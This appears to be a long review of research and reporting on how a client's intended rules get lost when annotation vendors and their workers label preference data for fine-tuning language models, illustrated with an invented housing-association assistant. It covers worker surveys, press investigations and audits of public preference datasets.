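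A quality expert at the annotation company called the lack of feedback loops "the most striking aspect" of the process. Teams cannot adjust their approach while they annotate, so they repeat their mistakes. Miceli and Posada found the same problem from the workers' side. Workers on the platforms had no way to send comments to clients, and those at the Argentine company raised concerns with managers, who hardly ever passed them on. Fear of losing income they depended on also discouraged many workers from asking questions.

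Some platform workers wrote guides for each other in Spanish, with translated definitions, examples and advice on how to avoid a ban. These guides restate the client's rules once more, and the client is unlikely to see them. They may be less common than the study suggests, because Miceli and Posada recruited through the online groups where workers share them.

Their main criticism is that clients use instructions to impose their own worldview on workers. A client paying for a model to follow its rules will see this as the purpose of the contract, and that seems fair for rules on length or forbidden statements. But obedient workers are poor at revealing mistakes in the instructions, because they would apply the 80-word limit without commenting on it.

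### How the rules change during a project

The companion paper *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) looks at the guidelines rather than the labels. It appears to use largely the same interviews, so the two papers should not count as separate samples. Gaps in the coverage of unusual cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews, and ambiguous requirements in 15. The underlying difficulty, as one expert put it, is that guidelines cannot be concise and also cover every detail.

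A researcher at a supplier said defining annotation requirements is "mostly an ad hoc process" that develops as the data comes in. When a client adds a new property to label, the annotation company has to send finished batches back for correction. Another interviewee's team could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. If the housing association decides in week three that "usually fail" counts as a prediction, nobody can tell which labels to redo unless someone has recorded which guidelines each batch followed.

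Late corrections are also expensive. One data scientist estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly in the first place. This fits the general complaint that teams skip planning to save money and then do the work twice.

### What carries over to language models

The findings on hand-offs, purpose and feedback should carry over fairly well. The problems they describe result from confidentiality, poor record-keeping and a lack of contact between firms, which have little to do with cameras. Nahar and colleagues, as well as Miceli and Posada, reported similar findings in quite different kinds of work.

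Ambiguity is probably a bigger problem for language models than for driving systems. An interviewee in the driving study recalled a set of categories from the US that had no entry for trams, a gap anyone could notice by looking at a European street. But the only way to check whether a language model's answer is brief enough is to ask the officers.

Overlong guidelines may matter less here, because the association's brief is one sentence, and if the annotator is itself a model, it can read 140 pages without much difficulty. Somebody still has to tell that model what the rules are for. The ranking of error types should not be applied beyond driving data, since Saeeda and colleagues counted how often experts in one industry mentioned each problem, not how often it occurred.

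### Why a label can differ from the one the client wanted

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and reports interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation projects, nine of whom had managed them. All ten were researchers in North America, so the interviews include no commercial vendors, but most had worked with text. The study separates five reasons why a label may be wrong, which need different fixes. The housing examples here are invented.

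| Source | Housing example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator does not follow the instructions | A tired annotator prefers an answer that says "you will win" | Retrain annotators or give them feedback |
| Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the label | The guidelines leave open whether "usually fail" is a prediction | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility: the data does not settle the label | The annotator cannot see whether a tenant or a caseworker asked | Add the missing information or drop the item |
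| Subjectivity: the label depends on personal values or beliefs | Annotators differ on whether an answer is condescending | Make the instructions or categories more precise |
| Identity: the wrong kind of annotator gave the label | An AI model gives its opinion where the association wanted tenants' opinions | Remove those annotators' labels |

Misjudging why annotators disagree wastes money and can be unfair to them. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that managers often treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay, when widespread disagreement more likely meant that the task was unclear or impossible.

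The 80-word limit does not fit well anywhere in the table, because the annotators correctly follow a clear instruction that is wrong. Harvey and colleagues treat this kind of problem as one of content validity, meaning how fully the labels capture the idea they are supposed to measure. One interviewee's team tested for this by asking people who knew the underlying theory to rate each proposed label for clarity and fit with the theory. The housing officers could review draft guidelines in the same way before labeling begins, and they would probably notice the problem with the word limit.

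Efforts to raise agreement can also remove meaning. One interviewee had worked on a project that marked gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Because speakers kept interrupting each other, the coders struggled to agree when they worked sentence by sentence. The team switched to longer passages, and agreement was expected to improve. But when a lawyer repeated a claim about a woman's sexual behaviour three times in a passage, the coders now counted it once, although the interviewee believed repetition affects listeners. A vendor whose client judges it by kappa has the same incentive to choose a unit that is easy to agree on.

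### Whether intermediaries improve a specification

An intermediary could fairly reply that clients often don't know what they want until somebody makes them be precise. Passi and Barocas partly support this, arguing that goals are rarely fully formed at the start and that people work them out while translating them into something a model can predict. CarCorp's staff had long discussed lead quality and still held several opinions about it when the project began.

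The housing association's brief also contains a contradiction. The assistant must give caseworkers full detail, but it must never predict how a dispute will end. This leaves unclear what it should do when a caseworker asks how similar complaints usually turn out. A consultant drafting guidelines would probably run into this question in the first week, perhaps before any of the officers had thought of it.

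Some interviews describe intermediaries doing this well. In Nahar and colleagues' study, one project manager wanted to claim that a model would produce no false positives, and a colleague from the model team objected. Two of the 28 organisations developed the product and the model in parallel and reported fewer problems because data scientists joined discussions early and could rule out unrealistic requirements. In the companion paper on driving data, a quality expert described testing guidelines on annotators and then revising the guidelines, and someone at the annotation company said that annotators, tool developers and product owners met before finalising requirements. The Argentine company wrote its instructions with its largest client, which had been a customer for years and paid to train the company's workers.

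Returning to a system's users can help too. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research, describes a project on a chatbot for a company's human resources department. The researchers interviewed six employees, turned their concerns into explicit requirements, built a prototype and held follow-up interviews to see whether it met them. The survey also notes that identifying stakeholders and reaching agreement among them need further study.

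But intermediaries also add things. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025), a paper on requirements interviews in software engineering, warns that analysts may miss requirements in a transcript or add others from their own knowledge that nobody can trace to the transcript. An addition may be sensible, especially from a consultant who has worked for other landlords, but the client needs to know that it is an addition. The annotation company that shortened its clients' guidelines did so for efficiency, which benefits the company at least as much as the client.

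None of these studies compared guidelines before and after an intermediary's changes with what the client wanted, so the evidence that intermediaries clarify requirements comes from practitioners' accounts of their own good practice. These accounts are convincing about whether intermediaries find contradictions, but much less convincing about how they resolve them. The specification improves if the consultant asks the officers whether the ban on predictions covers caseworkers. If she decides for herself, the guidelines will look just as clear, but the officers may never learn that there was a choice. The complaints about missing feedback loops suggest that intermediaries often decide without asking.

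The Argentine company records the changes its clients request, partly to protect itself if a client is dissatisfied. A record of the changes the vendor made on its own initiative would be more useful to the housing association.

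## Surveys and investigations of annotation vendors and their workers

Like vendors, annotators settle many unclear points themselves, and how well they do it depends partly on their training, their deadlines and how the vendor grades them. Surveys of workers and press investigations describe these conditions, which affect how annotators turn guidelines into labels. Most of the annotation work was for large technology companies and AI laboratories. The sources show how labels could go wrong, but none measured the effect on a finished model by comparing one trained on the affected labels with one trained on better labels.

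### Who answered the surveys

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, released the results that September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

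The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's questions about their job, so the percentages probably overstate how common the problems are. The report is also careless with some numbers, giving the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another.

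For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 people who managed annotation projects in several countries, and 12 practitioners, mostly engineers, who relied on labelled data. All three authors worked at Google, which buys a lot of annotation. Recruitment agencies found the participants, and each annotator received about $20, so a wish to complain probably had less influence on who took part. But most of the annotators labelled images and video for the car industry, and the interviews took place in 2020 and 2021.

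The two samples have different weaknesses. One consists of US workers, many part-time or freelance, who chose to answer a union survey, and the other consists mostly of salaried staff in India recruited by agencies. Both studies found time pressure and poor training, which makes those findings more believable than either study would alone.

### Too little time and training

AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks they are not adequately trained for. The figure counts everyone who did not answer "never", including people who have the problem about once a month, so the detailed answers are more useful.

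| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How effective was your training? | Highly 15%, moderately 49%, not effective 36% |
| How often do you get tasks you lack the training for? | Several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least monthly 37%, never 13% |
| Are the standards for staying in good standing clear? | Completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |

Forty-six percent had the problem at least several times a week, which is still bad for a client whose annotators must apply unfamiliar rules.

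Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of them said that time was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text.

Annotators in a hurry are likely to skim long answers, so in the housing association's project they would make most of their mistakes on the detailed answers for caseworkers. Some annotators skip tasks that take too long, and 33% said they did this frequently every week. If nobody else picks those tasks up, the association will get plenty of labels about brevity and few about full detail.

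Wang and colleagues report that vendors in India set annotators' targets without asking them what was reasonable. Some vendors timed a fast, an average and a slow annotator on sample data and used the mean. Companies commonly raised the target once most annotators could meet it. One annotator's daily target rose from 30 images to 65 in a few weeks, which cut the time available per image in an eight-hour day from 16 minutes to about seven.

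The same companies normally gave a few days of training before each project, but sometimes skipped it to impress the client with their speed. People who joined midway sat next to an experienced colleague and watched. This can work well, but trainees also pick up the colleague's misunderstandings, such as thinking that "complaints like yours usually fail" is acceptable.

Quality control did not make up for this. Vendors typically ran three rounds of checks and delivered batches at about 98% accuracy, but they measured accuracy against their own reading of the guidelines. One annotator told Wang and colleagues that a client rejected finished work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction that was missing from the original guidelines and that the vendor's checks therefore could not catch.

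The annotator also argued that the distinction was sometimes pointless, since a self-driving car would never get close to grass behind a fence. Whether or not he was right, his point was treated as laziness. The engineers who bought the labels had no direct way to contact the people who made them. Only two of the twelve thought contact was unnecessary, and more thought that knowing how the data was produced would improve its quality.

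### Labelling for the reviewer

Annotators who don't know how the vendor judges them have a good reason to work out what the reviewer likes and supply it. The former Outlier worker was an expert in business, but a reviewer without that expertise marked the answers down. The worker could appeal, but managers advised completing more tasks to raise the average score instead. An annotator who follows this advice will gradually learn to label as the reviewer would, so the client will get the reviewer's judgement instead of the specialist judgement it paid for.

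A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of responses they saw. Where the guidelines give no answer, the score can only measure agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. A fact-checker in Florida complained of instructions "thrown together" and then revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. The complaint about instructions matches what the interviews on driving data found about ambiguous guidelines.

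### Raters working outside their expertise

Google's raters assess chatbot answers in fields as different as medicine, architecture and astrophysics, according to a Guardian article quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Until late 2024, the guidelines for GlobalLogic's raters told them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes new internal guidance, obtained by TechCrunch, that told raters not to skip prompts that need specialist knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that the subject was outside their field.

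Raters who don't know enough to check an answer's content will judge it by its writing. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about a tenant's appeal. One is clumsy but gives the right deadline, and the other reads well but gives the wrong one. Twenty raters know housing law and choose the correct answer, while the other 80 choose the better-written one. A model trained on these labels learns to score the correct answer below the wrong one, with a margin of ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. Under the old guidance, the 80 would have skipped the task, and all the remaining labels would have been correct.

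The notes could prevent this if someone used them to filter the labels, so a client in the same position should ask whether the training file includes such notes.

Google told Engadget that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and that, in aggregate, they help measure how well its systems work. It added that raters also judge style and format, which requires no specialist knowledge. Both points are reasonable. If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, bad ratings would only make its scores misleading, though that can still lead a company to release the wrong version of a model. A client that trains directly on its vendor's labels is less protected, because errors in the labels can affect the model itself.

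A vendor may hire experts without using their expertise. One respondent with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the employer had recruited specialists in particular areas of biology, then given them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

Other projects may lack the experts altogether. In June 2025 Inc. magazine published an investigation, based on internal Scale AI documents, into "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism's summary, Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts in the relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, a term that covered gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated material. Scale denied that the spam reached customers.

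That denial is easier to believe for gibberish, which anyone can filter out, than for confident, well-written errors, which only an expert would notice. The programme reportedly lacked experts. The reporting does not show what reached Google or whether any Google model became worse.

### When annotators don't know the client

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, gives the fullest account of secrecy in annotation work. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of whom used pseudonyms for fear of retaliation. They were willing to talk to a reporter, often after losing work, so their accounts can't show how typical their projects were.

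On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists for judging answers. Managers called the buyer "the client" and did not tell Katya, one of the workers, whose model she was training or why. This secrecy is standard in the industry. Projects have code names, and workers who discover the client's identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues.

Ernest, a former online tutor, marked to the millisecond when people started and stopped speaking in short audio clips. Many clips included a listener saying "huh" or "I see". He assumed the aim was to help chatbots converse more naturally, but he didn't know. The aim could well determine whether a "huh" should count as a turn in the conversation, so annotators who assume different aims may mark the same clip differently.

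Chris, a television producer, said that workers who asked for guidance on Mercor's chat channels might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the words "Use your judgment". Lawyers, designers, writers and scientists complained that inexperienced managers gave contradictory instructions. When Mercor restarted a video-tagging job under a new name at lower pay, thousands of workers found that the team leaders and the help and support channels were gone.

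Some of the contradictions probably started with the buyers. People across the industry told Dzieza that a laboratory typically orders a batch of data, tests its effect on a model and then asks for something slightly different. The new tasks often take longer than the vendor allowed for in its price, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster. A senior employee at a large data company said that laboratories tell vendors little, sometimes because they don't yet know what data they need. A client changing its mind is not specification loss, but an annotator with two conflicting instructions can't tell whether that happened or a manager misread the brief.

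Mercor's spokesperson replied that projects can pause or end as the client's "scopes and needs evolve", and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. This reasonably addresses the stops and starts but doesn't explain the contradictory instructions.

The stops and starts also matter for labels, because workers who leave take what they have learned about borderline cases with them. The median respondent to the US survey had been with the same employer for a year. In a first-person account excerpted by Longreads, a worker describes joining and losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, each time losing access to the documents without warning. Mercor said it tries to give as much notice as possible.

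Clients have good reasons for secrecy, since guidelines can reveal what a company's next product will do and where its current model is weak, and competitors often use the same vendors. *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*, a piece of investor research by Sacra, reports that after Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in June 2025, Google planned to end its contracts with Scale because labelling vendors often see clients' private datasets and prototypes.

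TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 documents from Scale's projects that anyone with the link could open, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for work on Google's models. Some of the files were editable, so a stranger could have changed what annotators read. There is no sign that anyone did, but a client that approves guidelines should make sure annotators work from a locked copy.

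A less respectable motive is to keep pay low. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that laboratories benefit when workers can't use their experience to bargain.

None of these reasons requires the vendor to hide the purpose of every rule. For the housing association, it would be enough to tell annotators that the client is a landlord and why it bans predictions, which reveals no name or trade secret. This would be harder for an AI laboratory, which often wants to hide the purpose of a task.

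### Annotators who secretly use AI

Vendors sell human judgement, and their contracts usually forbid annotators to use a chatbot for the work, but some do it anyway. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media in September. The largest of these projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Two contractors said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted using it and showed what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. Nobody gave a figure for how many annotators do this, and a count of dismissals would miss those who hide it well.

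Time pressure is one cause. A retail expert on a Mercor project had to write requests that an AI model would fail at, and her target fell from eight hours per task to five, then three and a half. She told Dzieza that she switched off the company's monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they could not answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Chris also switched off the software, but he did it to work unpaid. Both made the tasks look quicker than they were. If a vendor sets its next target from such records, that target will also be too short.

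Covert AI use could do more harm than carelessness, because annotators who consult the same chatbot will make the same mistakes. Suppose annotators working on their own pick the answer the housing officers favour 90% of the time, and then 30% of them start doing something else.

| What 30% of the annotators do | Labels for the answer the officers favour | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 90% | +2.20 |
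| Click at random | 78% | +1.27 |
| Choose the worse answer on purpose | 66% | +0.66 |
| Copy a chatbot that always picks the other answer | 63% | +0.53 |

Copying the chatbot does slightly more damage than deliberate sabotage, because the saboteurs sometimes misjudge which answer is worse and choose the right one by accident. If more than 44% of annotators copied the chatbot, the model would learn the opposite of the officers' rule.

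The example assumes a chatbot that gets this rule wrong. A chatbot that always agreed with the officers would raise the share of correct labels to 93%, and some clients openly choose models as annotators for that reason. With covert use, though, the client has not chosen the model or tested it against the rules, and is paying for human judgement it does not get.

Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and work that arrives suspiciously fast. Internal guidance forbids reviewers to use detection software, which it describes as unreliable, or to tell annotators what raised suspicion. These clues may help with written answers, but they are much less useful for preference pairs, where the annotator only clicks on one of two responses. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately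 removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox about sabotaging the work by either choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and the arithmetic supports that view. If 5% of annotators deliberately gave wrong labels, the share of correct labels in the example would fall only from 90% to 86%. Sabotage would matter much more in a small project, where one person might label every example of a rare kind of complaint.

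One engineering team in the study by Wang and colleagues identified struggling annotators by hiding test items with known answers among the ordinary tasks. The housing association could do the same with pairs its own officers had labelled, provided that neither the vendor nor the annotators knew which pairs they were. A poor score would show the association which labels to keep out of training, though not whether the annotator was rushed, misinformed or copying a chatbot.

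## Audits of preference datasets: what the labels record

The housing association has to plan hidden test pairs before annotation starts. After annotation, researchers can still examine the dataset and try to work out what the annotators were responding to.

The oldest check is an agreement rate. In 2022 OpenAI reported that the annotators for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That year Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers on its early helpfulness and harmlessness data. If each response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.46 and 0.26.

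Anthropic's rate is closer to what a client needs because it compares annotators with the people who wanted the data. But it doesn't measure how well the crowdworkers followed rules, because they had few to follow. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, quote Anthropic's explanation that it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful.

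An overall agreement rate also does not show how disagreement is spread across pairs. Two annotators would agree 73% of the time if, on each pair, 84% of all annotators favoured the same answer, or if everyone chose the same answer on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. In the second case, more than half of the labels would be worthless.

The four audits below examine the link from instructions to labels, mostly in public, general-purpose datasets. Three use Anthropic's data, so they are not fully independent, and none had a client's specification to compare the labels with. A client's private data may be better, because its rules are narrower and its annotators may have been properly trained, or worse, given the deadlines and secrecy that annotators describe.

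### Whether annotators agree with themselves

People often answer survey questions they have no opinion on. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for non-attitudes in two datasets where annotators give scores out of 100 instead of choosing between two responses. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is.

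The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are included, and was about 55% in a robustness check with a much larger pool of pairs.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, an annotator had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that explained the change. They attributed 14 to preferences that people make up on the spot, depending on what they notice first. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real opinion that had not settled. These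 are the researchers' interpretations, and they cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't show what share of all labels are non-attitudes.

Wording also affected the scores. Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts made the same request in different words, and 17% of the annotators' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

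To see whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator:

1. Three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers keep only the labels on which all three agree.
2. For each theme in which an annotator scored at least five prompts, they calculate the variance of the scores, a measure of how spread out they are.
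3. They draw random sets of the same size from all of that annotator's scores and calculate the average variance.
4. They divide the first variance by the second.

If an annotator's scores for self-harm prompts have a variance of 300 and her scores for random sets of prompts have an average variance of 600, her ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means her scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

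Annotators with below-median ratios scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others. Removing the high-inconsistency annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency therefore skewed in one direction, and averaging over more annotators of the same kind would not remove it. In a simulation described in an appendix, which used panels of five annotators, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the consistent half and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

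The ratio can also make careful annotators look inconsistent, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who scores mild prompts lower than severe ones will have a higher ratio and a lower average score than one who gives every prompt on the theme 95. This may explain some of the apparent link between inconsistency and leniency. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

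The association's simplest precaution is to let annotators record no preference. If two answers about a boiler repair are equally brief and neither makes a prediction, an annotator has no basis for choosing between them. The association can also ask the vendor to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

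Repeated items would not reveal a systematic misreading, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer each time. To find differences in interpretation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether some groups read an item differently.

### Whether the item, the format or the annotator causes disagreement

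Vendors may treat disputed items as inherently difficult. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this assumption in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by having the same people label the same items in two formats. Thirty-three computer science students labelled 720 prompts from Anthropic's data, each with two responses, and two students labelled each item. In one format they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other they chose the better response, or neither, and marked how much better it was. The instructions were deliberately generic and did not define "quality".

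| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two students make the same choice | 54% | 59% |
| Two students choose opposite responses | 14% | 19% |
| Kappa for the choice | 0.38 | 0.40 |

For separate ratings, the higher-rated response counts as the choice. In the remaining cases, only one student had no preference. Neither format was clearly more reliable, although developers usually prefer comparisons because they expect them to be.

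The two formats did not produce the same labels, however. A student's ratings and direct choice for the same item matched 60% of the time and pointed to opposite responses 12% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical lists. Much of the disagreement therefore depended on how the researchers asked the question. Part of it may also be the kind of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found, since the students did the two tasks at different times.

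They also obtained labels from eight small language models, of at most 8 billion parameters, by checking which response each model could predict better. Most of the model pairs they compared agreed strongly, with kappas above 0.8, but the models' labels matched the students' only moderately. The models also disagreed with each other about almost entirely different items than the students did. Today's much larger models may agree more closely with human annotators.

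Dropping the ambiguous items removed 13% of the data and raised kappa for the comparison scores from 0.43 to 0.72. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as a sign that the remaining data is of high quality, but removing disagreements will always raise agreement. In a client's project, the discarded items may include the ones the officers most need to see, where two rules conflict. For example, a tenant's question may need a long answer because two deadlines apply.

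### How often the rules leave the decision to the annotator

Buyl and colleagues measured how much room a set of rules leaves for annotators' own judgement, which they call discretion. They first ask which response in a pair follows each rule better. The answer can be the first, the second or neither. They then sort the pairs into three cases, which would look like this for the housing association:

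| Shorter | Avoids a prediction | Gives the deadline | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Neither | Consensus: the rules favour A |
| A | B | B | Conflict: the annotator must decide which rule matters more |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference: the rules give no guidance |

Consensus needs only one rule to favour a response and none to favour the other. From these cases they calculate three measures:

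1. **Arbitrariness** is how often annotators choose against a consensus. If the rules agree on 60 pairs and annotators pick the other response in 12, arbitrariness is 12 / 60 = 20%.
2. **Supremacy** is how often one rule beats another when they conflict. If brevity conflicts with the ban on predictions in 20 pairs and annotators choose the shorter answer in 15, brevity wins 75% of the time.
3. **Priority** turns these win rates into a ranking. Each rule gets a weight, and the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between two weights into a predicted win rate. With only these two rules, the gap is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 in favour of brevity.

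The officers consider the ban their most important rule, so they would want a large gap in the other direction. The ranking is more useful to a client than an agreement rate because it shows which rule the annotators put first, and the client can compare that with its own priorities.

Buyl and colleagues applied the method to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. They used 21 principles from an earlier project on public input into AI rules, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o judge which response followed each principle better. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they agreed or gave no guidance. Where the principles agreed on a response, human annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data. In the PKU data, they did so 14.4% of the time when judging overall preference,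 20.0% when judging helpfulness and 14.0% when judging safety.

"Arbitrariness" is a harsh name for this, because the annotators had not worked from these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the pairs. GPT-4o's arbitrariness was below 1%, but only because its choices were compared with its own judgements of the principles. The 28.9% therefore measures how far crowdworkers' choices differed from one model's reading of rules that the researchers picked later. The same measure would be much more informative if a client used its own rules and its officers checked the judgements.

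Writing more rules will not remove discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding rules leaves fewer pairs without guidance but probably creates more conflicts between rules, and that narrowing the rules to reduce conflicts leaves more pairs undecided.

They also checked whether the annotators' priorities carried over to models trained on the data. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's data ranked the principles much as the annotators had, with 14% and 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order. For the language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, slightly worse than before training. The annotators' priorities may have been lost in this last step, but the researchers only asked the language models to judge pairs of responses and did not examine the answers they would give to users. The worse of the two went against the consensus about two-thirds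 of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may simply have been bad at the judging task.

### Recovering the annotators' rules from their choices

Nobody would think to include every habit of annotators in a list of principles. *What's In My Human Feedback?* describes a way to find these habits without a list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, proceed as follows:

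1. They turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference with a few features out of a possible 32. A typical pair has about four.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any description that doesn't fit.
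4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen when length stays the same.

The first three steps don't use the labels. They show only how the responses differ, and annotators can express preferences only about those differences. If none of the sampled answers to tenants predicts an outcome, no label can record the ban on predictions. The consultancy could check this before paying for labels.

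Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the effects were large:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by chatbot users | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
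| Anthropic's data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The last row could easily mislead a developer. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain it, because three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. But a reward model may learn to mark it down even when it is relevant. Similarly, if annotators reject several answers that mention the housing ombudsman because those answers are off-topic, the association's assistant may learn not to mention the ombudsman to tenants who need one.

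When used to predict annotators' choices, the features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some Community Alignment annotators had also written down their reasons, which the method did not use. At least one of a pair's active features matched the stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

In the LMArena data, many of the refusals that users voted against were correct refusals of toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% before the change (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores barely changed. They did not train a language model with it. Even so, a client that found its annotators preferring predictions could try reversing those labels without buying a new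 dataset.

The same feature can help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in Anthropic's data. A developer that adds public data to a client's small dataset may therefore bring in preferences that contradict the client's rules.

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain the choices. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including LMArena voters' preference against refusals, which the earlier method did not find. A client could compare either list with its own rules when a vendor delivers the data. But the features in Movva and colleagues' method are correlations, and the embeddings probably do not capture whether an answer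 is correct. The method would probably detect that annotators prefer answers that include a deadline, but not that they prefer answers in which the deadline is wrong.

### When disagreement is legitimate

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as a defect, because people have different values and a developer that removes the annotators who disagree may be removing a minority's views. This argument is strong when a chatbot serves the general public. Ghafouri and colleagues accept it where the disagreement reflects real preferences, but they want developers to check first that it does. If annotators merely understand "helpful" differently, the remedy is again to rewrite the instructions.

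The annotators' own values are mostly irrelevant when a model is fine-tuned to follow a single client's rules. The most divisive feature that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Both preferences are reasonable, and a general chatbot could learn which one each user has. But if the housing association wants short paragraphs, only the 18% happen to have given the right labels, and a majority vote would teach the model to use lists.

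Tenants' views on tone remain an exception. For the other rules, the vendor should send disputed pairs to the officers instead of deleting them, although the officers may also disagree with one another.

The officers won't have to decide every pair, because the three rules in the housing table can conflict in only three combinations, and the officers could settle each conflict once. The 21 principles Buyl and colleagues used can conflict in 210 combinations.

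## Studies of disagreement among domain experts

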